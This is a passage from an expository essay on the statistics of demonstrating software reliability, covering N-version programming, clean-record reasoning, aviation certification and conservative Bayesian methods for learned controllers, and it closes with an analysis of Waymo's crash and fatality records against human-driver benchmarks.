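*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

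Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was ten times that, about 100 standard deviations higher.

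About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in those 37 cases. Knight and Leveson found no flaw in the specification that would explain the shared faults, which occurred across the two universities as well as within them.

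People making the same mistakes is only part of the explanation. Littlewood describes a subtler cause, which is that some inputs are harder than others. This would make versions fail together even if the teams were independent in every reasonable sense. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version independently fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

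The designer of a learned controller might train several networks and let them vote. Fog or an unusual encounter between aircraft is likely to be hard for all of them, particularly if they learned from the same examples.

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment had limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses, the programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and the result might not apply to other problems. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had never claimed that voting was useless. Littlewood, too, accepts that several versions are usually more reliable than one, but it is hard to say how much more reliable they are in a given case.

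The other big objection to writing several versions used to be cost, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Lower cost doesn't make joint failures easier to measure, and if a single model writes all the versions, there is less reason than in 1986 to expect them to contain different mistakes.

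Littlewood does describe an arrangement in which multiplication may be legitimate. A complex main system has a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault at all, the combined chance of failure is at most

10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 per demand

This assumes that a fault in the backup is unrelated to failure of the main system. That assumption is easier to believe than the assumption that two complex programs fail independently. The 1% figure, however, has to come from judgement about the proof.

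### How much a clean record supports

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a simple way to judge how much a failure-free test shows. As Littlewood summarizes it, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running that many more hours without a failure.

The result is easy to derive if one starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and assumes a constant rate. After t0 hours without a failure, low rates have become more plausible than high ones, and averaging over them gives

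P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0 / (t0 + t)

This probability of no failure is one half when the further flight time, t, equals the clean test time, t0. For a 10-hour flight after 300 clean hours of testing, it is 300/310, or 97%, which is too low for any passenger to accept. For a 95% chance of completing 60 million hours without the failure, a fleet would first need 19 times as many clean hours, or 1.14 billion. This method differs from the one that gave 3 billion hours, but the test it requires is no more practical.

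The starting assumption can be challenged, because an assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Strong earlier evidence would shorten the test, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' road example.

Direct testing works for less demanding targets. Littlewood's example is the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Its designers originally wanted no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size after the reactor was licensed. Before licensing, the tests had not been representative of real demands, and the experts who weighed all the evidence would accept only a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough for the plant.

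For systems that need much lower failure rates, Butler and Finelli saw no option but to relax the requirement until testing can confirm it or to give up trying to confirm it by experiment. Civil aviation in effect chose the second for software. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of today's airborne software standard, sets no numerical failure rate for software, on the grounds that the methods for estimating one could not be trusted. Littlewood objects that this leaves readers to assume that good development practice achieves 10^-9 failures per hour, which nobody has shown.

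He distinguishes, though, between achieving a failure rate and demonstrating it in advance. He notes that the service records of civil aircraft have matched what their engineers claimed beforehand, but he also mentions the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent. A learned controller might well be safe enough for an aircraft, but the test hours would look the same if it were a thousand times less safe.

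### What certification flights are for

Regulators require only a tiny fraction of those hours. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets a minimum of 300 hours for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine and 150 hours for others. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the same 300-hour minimum. The CAA's *GM 21.A.35(f)(1) Flying Time for Function and Reliability Testing* adds that at least 150 of the 300 hours should be on an aircraft built to the production standard.

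If an aircraft flies 300 hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once every 100 hours on average. Showing that it fails no more than once every 1,000 hours, the limit for minor failures, would take 3,000 hours without a failure. An aircraft with a fault that caused a catastrophe every 100,000 hours on average, 10,000 times the allowed rate, would still have a 99.7% chance of completing 300 hours without one.

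Under the UK rule, the flights are meant to check that the aircraft complies with its certification requirements and to provide only "reasonable assurance" that it and its parts are reliable and work properly. ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, explains in its training material that the US version requires reasonable assurance, not technical certainty.

A few hundred hours can be plenty for these purposes. Faults that appear every few dozen hours will probably show up in that time. Test pilots also fly the aircraft at progressively more extreme speeds, heights and weights to find the limits of safe flight. Engineers compare the measurements with their calculations, and if the two agree, they can use the calculations for conditions that nobody has flown. This works because an aircraft's physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly, so its stalling speed at two weights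 is a good guide to its stalling speed at a weight in between. A network's advice is harder to predict this way, because it may switch from a left turn to a right one somewhere between two tested encounters.

Hobbs and colleagues planned an investigative test of this kind. The flights would take place by day, in clear weather, between set altitudes, and with no other traffic nearby except an aircraft taking photographs. The lead aircraft would fly a planned manoeuvre, and in some tests it would be a computer simulation. If another aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take over. Such flights can show whether a network trained in simulation behaves as expected in real flight, and whether the monitor steps in when it should. Their hours don't count as ordinary operation, because the precautions remove many of the situations in which the network would be most likely to fail.

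## The assumptions behind these numbers

The 275 million miles and the 3 billion hours come from the same simple model. None of its assumptions is quite true, and relaxing them can raise or lower the number of miles or hours required.

| Assumption | Effect of relaxing it on the miles or hours required |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is constant | Little, if the mix of conditions stays the same |
| Failures are independent | Raises them if failures come in clusters |
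| Test conditions match later use | Raises them if use is harder than the test, lowers them if it is easier |
| The system stays fixed | Raises them; at worst, each update restarts the count |
| The benchmark is known | Raises them, because the limit has to allow for error |
| Miles are the only evidence | Lowers them if the other evidence is strong, raises them if it is weak |

### A steady rate and independent failures

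A car is more likely to crash on an icy night than on a dry afternoon, so its failure rate isn't constant. For a clean record this matters less than one might expect. If the chance of a death in mile i is F_i and the miles are independent, the chance of no death at all is

(1 − F_1)(1 − F_2) … (1 − F_n) ≈ e^-(F_1 + F_2 + … + F_n)

The calculation depends only on the sum of the failure rates over all the test miles, and therefore only on their average. The rate can vary during the test without changing the 275 million miles required, provided that later driving has the same mix of good and bad conditions.

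The assumption that failures are independent matters more. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a car into a series of mistakes, rough weather can put a flight control system under growing stress, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and so cause the next. Failures can also cluster across a fleet, because every car runs the same network and a fog bank reaches many cars at once. Test miles from many cars in the same fog are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of miles spread over many separate fogs.

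Salako and Zhao use a model that adds one number, λ, the chance that the mile after a failure also brings a failure. When F is small, the chance of n clean miles in this model is about e^-(nF(1 − λ)), so at 95% confidence

n ≈ 3 / (F × (1 − λ))

If λ is 0.5, the 275 million miles become 550 million, and if it is 0.9, they become 2.75 billion. The mileage rises because the same number of failures comes in fewer, larger bursts, so a test can more easily miss them all. λ is probably small for deaths in consecutive miles of one car, because a car that has just killed somebody usually stops. Clustering is more plausible across a fleet or among less serious failures.

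### "Proven in use"

Engineers make a "proven in use" argument when they claim that a system is reliable enough because it has run for a long time without failing. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) states that IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts such experience only for an identical system under identical conditions.

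Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain why it is not enough for new operating conditions to be similar to the old ones. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and operating records usually leave it out. If a new application occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

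Before putting, say, 100 million failure-free hours into the formula, a developer must show that the software's output depends only on its current input, or that the software returns to a known state between runs. Someone must also have noticed and recorded every failure. If the records contain only half of them, the required distance doubles. The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. If the monitor's error log doesn't distinguish missed dangers from needless braking, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

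Successive decisions in a closed loop are not separate trials, so they do not meet the first condition, even when the controller is a feedforward network with fixed weights and no memory. A whole trip or aircraft encounter is a better unit, so twenty pieces of advice in one 20-second ACAS Xu encounter count as one trial.

A mismatch between test and use can increase the test distance needed. Suppose a car's fatal failures all happen in fog, which makes up 0.1% of the test miles and 1% of later driving. The death rate in use is then ten times the rate in the test, so the distance the car must drive without a death also rises tenfold, to 2.75 billion miles. In the worst case, the multiplier is the largest ratio of any condition's share of later use to its share of the test. If a condition in later use never came up in the test, that ratio is infinite and no test distance is enough.

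Testers can also use the mismatch deliberately. Salako and colleagues show that if situations in which the system is more likely to fail make up a larger share of the test than of service, and each kind of situation is otherwise the same in both, the failure rate in service will be no higher than in the test. Testers have to know which situations those are, which is harder with a learned controller than with a machine whose physical limits they understand.

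The demand for identical conditions would, if taken literally, rule out nearly all experience as evidence. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict. A small change can make a reliable system unreliable but seldom does, so old evidence is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

### An uncertain benchmark

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, points out that the human rate varies with many factors and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one. The number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is inversely proportional to the human rate chosen. It is 612 million miles at the Massachusetts rate of 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles, and 188 million at Mississippi's rate of 1.60.

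The distance needed to show that a car is safer than human drivers is especially sensitive to an error in the assumed human rate. By the formula based on the normal distribution, a car 20% safer than the 2013 human rate needs 11.3 billion miles. If the right human rate for its roads is 10% lower than the assumed one, the gap between car and human halves, and the distance quadruples to 45 billion miles.

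### What driving adds to earlier confidence

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road, and Bayesian inference can take that knowledge into account. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and an assessor seldom has evidence for more than a point or two on it.

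In 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, introduced a way to avoid specifying a full prior distribution. They and others have since developed it as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

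For the RAND problem, Zhao and colleagues need two beliefs. The first is that, with probability θ, the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The second is that the rate is certainly no lower than some floor, because tyres and engines would fail even in a car with perfect software. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p, where p is greater than ε, is at least

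C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior is the one in the earlier example, with the bad car only just above the limit p, where it is hardest to tell from a good one. Solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

The distances of 69 million and 476 million miles given earlier come from this formula, with the human rate as p and a hundredth of it as ε. Other starting beliefs give the following:

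| Belief before the test that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with an even chance needs almost exactly the RAND distance. Under the formula, no amount of driving supports a claim stronger than the engineering goal, and the required distance grows without limit as p approaches ε.

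A single death greatly increases the required mileage. The least favourable good car is now one at the floor, because such a car would almost never have caused the death. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10^-15 deaths per mile. With that floor and a 90% starting belief, the general form of their theorem requires 1.56 billion miles, 22 times the distance required with no deaths. A classical test that allows one death from the outset requires 435 million. Raising the floor to 10^-12 would cut the theorem's requirement by more than 600 million miles, to about 920 million, yet nobody can measure the floor by driving. More caution is warranted after a death, but the amount here depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of floor.

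Salako and Zhao add doubt about whether failures are independent, and find that more clean miles can eventually reduce confidence. In a simplified example, an assessor gives a 90% chance that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. They give a 5% chance that it is slightly worse than human drivers and its failures are independent, and a 5% chance that it is equally bad but its failures all come together, so that it either fails from the start or never fails. A clean record does nothing to rule out the last possibility, however long it gets. Confidence that the car is the very safe one peaks at about 94.5%, then falls to 86% after 10 billion clean miles, because by then even a car that safe would probably have killed someone. In practice, such a long clean record would raise the suspicion that the test was too easy or that the testers were missing failures.

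In aviation, an assessor's final confidence depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a controller's catastrophic failure rate is at most 10^-10 per hour. By the formula, 300 hours of certification flying without a catastrophic failure raise their confidence in the 10^-9 limit by about two millionths of a percentage point. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion, Strigini (2025) recalls that he and Littlewood reached this conclusion in 1993. He adds that even after later work, including the work on road vehicles, strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence one can justify beforehand.

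The doubt that remains can matter more than the headline claim. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10^-7 per flight and 10% have one of 10^-2. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is runs a risk of up to

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3

That is 10,000 times the claimed figure. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why halving a 10% doubt can lower the estimated risk more than improving the claimed rate tenfold.

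### When the software changes

Koopman's first objection to the RAND calculation is that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the test miles driven before it. If a retrained network counts as a new system, its mileage starts again from zero. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 421,000 miles a week. A week without a death would show, at 95% confidence, only that the current version's fatality rate is less than about 650 times the human rate. To complete the 275 million miles between weekly updates, a company would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night.

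A death during testing could also make the existing data obsolete, because the company would have to redesign or update the car, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

Starting from zero makes sense even after a minor update, because the update can break behavior that was safe. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) reports simulations in which an original driving policy was unsafe in 244 scenarios and safe in 1,464. An edited policy, which intervened selectively, repaired 117 of the unsafe scenarios but broke 13 of the safe ones. A comparison policy remained safe in only 871 of the 1,464. The selective edit was clearly an improvement overall, but it still broke nearly 1% of the scenarios that had been safe, and the death rates at issue on the road are around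 one death per 100 million miles.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a net gain of this kind can hide failures in cases that the previous version handled. It recommends recording which checks engineers ran on which version, and marking checks as stale when a component they depend on changes. Human drivers take over from test cars less often as the technology matures, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this trend doesn't show that every update helped. There is the least evidence for the latest version, which is the one that matters.

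For old miles to count, the assessor needs an argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. Let φ be their confidence in that argument, n_A the clean miles of the old version, n_B those of the new one, and N the total. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when φ + θ is greater than 1, the confidence in the new version is at least

C ≈ G / (G + (1 − θ)e^(−pN) + (1 − φ)e^(−p × n_B)), where G = (φ + θ − 1)e^(−εN)

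G stands for the case in which both versions meet the goal. In the second term, both just miss the limit, so all N miles count against it. In the third, the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the limit. Only the new miles count against that possibility. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and θ is 90%, the new version needs these clean miles of its own:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
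|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million. An assessor who could justify the 90% belief about the new version directly would need only 69 million miles, without using the old record. The old miles are therefore useful only if the assessor is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm.

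Under this theorem, as with the doubts about independence, a very long clean record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one, because it favours the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one isn't. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement, that the new version is no worse than the old with probability φ, whatever the old version's failure rate. As the old version's clean record grows, confidence in the new version, before it has driven at all, approaches φ. An assessor who was 10% sure of the new version on its own merits, but 90% sure of unconditional improvement, could then need as few as 69 million new miles instead of 476 million.

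Their example is a safety system that gains an additional, independent monitor. Barring mistakes in the design, the new system can fail only where the old one failed, so its failure rate cannot be higher. Retraining does not guarantee this. An assessor might estimate φ from how often past updates made things worse, but for deaths that would mean comparing the death rates of successive versions, which takes the billions of miles that the argument was meant to avoid. The assessor would have to use more common failures, such as minor crashes or failed simulator tests, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) accepts that some evidence may remain valid after retraining, and calls for experiments to find out what targeted retesting misses that repeating every test would catch.

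The same mathematics applies when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and is about to drive there in summer, when difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 failure-free summer ones. That figure is for a modest target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios and a change that ought to make driving easier. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

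### Why learned controllers strain the assumptions

Distribution shift is a difference between how often inputs occur in the data used to train or test a system and how often they occur in use. It can affect any program, but engineers can often work out from hand-written code what it will do in an untested situation, which they can seldom do from a network's weights. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that three learned driving policies collided more often on routes designed to test generalization than on the benchmark's other routes.

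Small changes in driving conditions matter more when the danger comes from a rare combination of them. Suppose that three conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and temporary lane markings, each occur on 1% of miles, independently of one another. All three coincide on one mile in a million, or 275 miles of a 275-million-mile test. A car that killed someone once in every 500 such miles, and never otherwise, would have a 58% chance of finishing the test without a death. Now suppose each condition is twice as common in a second city. Someone comparing the cities one condition at a time would see only that doubling, but the combination would be eight times as common, and the car would kill people at nearly one and a half times the human rate.

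If a retrained network brakes earlier or leaves larger gaps, other drivers will behave differently around it, even on the same streets. An update can therefore break two assumptions at once, by changing both the system and its operating conditions. The developer knows when an update happens, but *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that changes in operating conditions are harder to identify.

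### Where reliability can be measured

Butler and Finelli's argument against measurement concerned extremely low failure rates. For less demanding rates, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even a rough number is better than none. He imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10^-5 and the backup 10^-2. Engineers sometimes give the program an implausibly low rate, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the part to improve. If they can justify only 10^-2 for the program, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10^-4, ten times that of C, so engineers should work on the program and backup first.

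Ashmore's tests were also quick to run. About 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of 10^-6 per demand at 99% confidence. His equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so 32 cores could finish in under eight minutes. Within a day, the same cores could test every possible input to a small program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags. A camera image has far too many possible values to test them all. If the target is a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour, the same confidence takes 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore admits is barely plausible.

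Despite the conditions they attach, Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability of software that performs safety functions, but they know of very few who have done so adequately. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ashmore's million-to-one target for a program that acts on demand is within reach, but a target of 10^-9 per hour for a controller that acts continuously is not.

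Another way to bring the target within reach is to make a claim about a shorter period. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply this to airliners. If q is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and f is its chance of failing on a flight if it does have one, the chance of n flights without a failure is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n

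The probability of flying without a failure never falls below q, however large n becomes. Regulators also want some protection in case the software has a fault, and the authors calculate that failure-free experience equal to about a tenth of the flights ahead provides it. A thousand test flights would therefore be enough for roughly the next 10,000, perhaps the first months of a small fleet, and those flights would then support a longer period. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification of airliner software works. The argument suits a learned controller less well, since Salako and Zhao do not expect machine-learning-based driving software ever to be free of faults. Without a substantial q, the formula no longer has a useful lower limit, and the prediction depends on f and the length of the period.

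*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops a similar approach for self-driving cars. It calculates how much further a fleet can drive before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed level, such as 10% over the next year, rather than a death rate for all time. Each safe period extends that distance. The public still bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, and an update can interrupt the process at any stage. A growing fleet also uses up the permitted miles sooner, so the company has to limit how fast it adds cars.

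## What the records of driverless cars show

The imaginary fleet in the RAND report needed 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven nearly as far by the end of June 2026. They had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In June, Waymo (2026) put its pace at more than 4 million miles a week, so the total had probably passed 350 million by December.

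### Waymo's crash counts

Waymo compares these miles with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. In the latest comparison, which Waymo announced on 24 September 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a difference of 55 crashes. The underlying counts are easy to recover. If human drivers would have had B such crashes and Waymo had x, then

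B − x = 55 and x / B = 1 − 0.948

so B is 58 and x is 3. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

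The intervals come from the Poisson distribution and treat the human figure as exact. If the true average were 8.77 serious crashes over this distance, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer, and if it were 0.62, there would be the same chance of seeing three or more. Dividing both averages by 58 gives 15% and 1% of the human rate. Waymo's own method also allows for chance in the human count, but this hardly changes the intervals because people drive so many miles in these cities.

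The evidence from single cities is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet just as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

The count of three may also be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of federal crash reports, found four Waymo reports labelled serious, with hospitalization, between June 2025 and July 2026. Even if all four qualified and none had already been counted, the count would be 7 against 58, which is still 88% fewer, with an interval of 75% to 95%.

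### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The number of crashes expected of human drivers matters more than the statistics. RAND's national figure for human drivers was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 209 injuries over Waymo's distance. Compared with that, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would look like hardly any improvement. Waymo's benchmark is 1,024, nearly five times as high, so the case for the cars depends on whether the difference is justified.

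Waymo's comparison with human drivers corrects for most of the difference in where they drive. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. City streets have more crashes per mile than the national mix of roads, which includes freeways and empty highways. Within each county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Denser areas generally have higher crash rates, and a taxi service spends much of its time in them.

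The next adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore divides the police count of injury crashes by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes, and the estimated reduction would be 513 crashes (74%) instead of 841. The national estimate may not fit these five cities, and Waymo gives no confidence interval for it. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they should.

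Waymo also counts crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as bad if it were compared with their combined rate of one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

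San Francisco strongly affects the total because its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. It accounts for 30% of the miles but over half of the expected injury crashes. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about three quarters for injury crashes and 93% for serious crashes. The serious-crash result would remain statistically significant unless the overall benchmark were more than six times too high.

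Some differences remain between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That probably explains little of the reduction in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

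### An independent count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by removing the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than raising the human figure to include unreported crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the study, which used crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024.

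The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. That left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A deployed airbag was always enough to meet this standard, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Of the 736 crashes, 22% met the standard. Waymo vehicles accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them with no human driver.

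Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. At the human crash rate, Waymo's distance would have produced about 200 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64, which is 68% fewer, and the exact 95% interval for that count puts the reduction between 59% and 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the 82% in Waymo's own figures.

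The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The San Francisco result is surprising because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures don't contradict each other, since they cover different outcomes and periods, but the IIHS result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the evidence from San Francisco.

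The study's result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If they had counted twice as many, the reduction would have been 36%. The study is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Its main value is that outside researchers used a different correction and reached a similar answer for injuries.

Insurance claims offer another check that comes closer to measuring fault, because people claim against a driver's insurer when they hold that driver responsible. Waymo summarizes two studies led by the reinsurer Swiss Re. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, no injury claims over that distance shows only that the rate is below about 0.8 per million miles. The second covered 25 million miles and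 found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the advantage. Waymo's own staff took part in this research, and three of the first study's six authors also worked on the company's crash comparisons.

### Who was at fault

Waymo's comparison counts all crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for the human drivers in the benchmark. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined fault separately, using Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Two crashes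 involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

Only one of the 78 cases involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in a way that might have been the Waymo's fault. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph. However, the descriptions come from the company, and reviewers could not question the other drivers.

The reductions for different kinds of crash fit this pattern. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at an intersection but can do little about being rear-ended at a red light.

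Waymo's more typical mistake is to stop where it shouldn't. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two passengers complained of back pain. Nothing hit the Waymo, and the company leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data also leave out vehicles that weren't hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours Waymo because its cars' typical mistake is to get in the way of other traffic.

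### Deaths

Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo up to August 2026. None has a final finding of fault.

- On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with a car behind it. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an SUV then hit them at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five.
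- On 14 September 2025 in Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. A second vehicle then struck the rider, who died. Police sought a hit-and-run charge against its driver.
- On 7 August 2026 in Dallas, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he and an empty Waymo collided. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) attributes this account to the police. Waymo reported that its car had slowed to about 5 mph.

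The first two fall within the 271.3 million miles. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused 3.0 deaths on average over that distance. The exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so Waymo's death rate could be anywhere from 92% lower than the human rate to 2.4 times as high.

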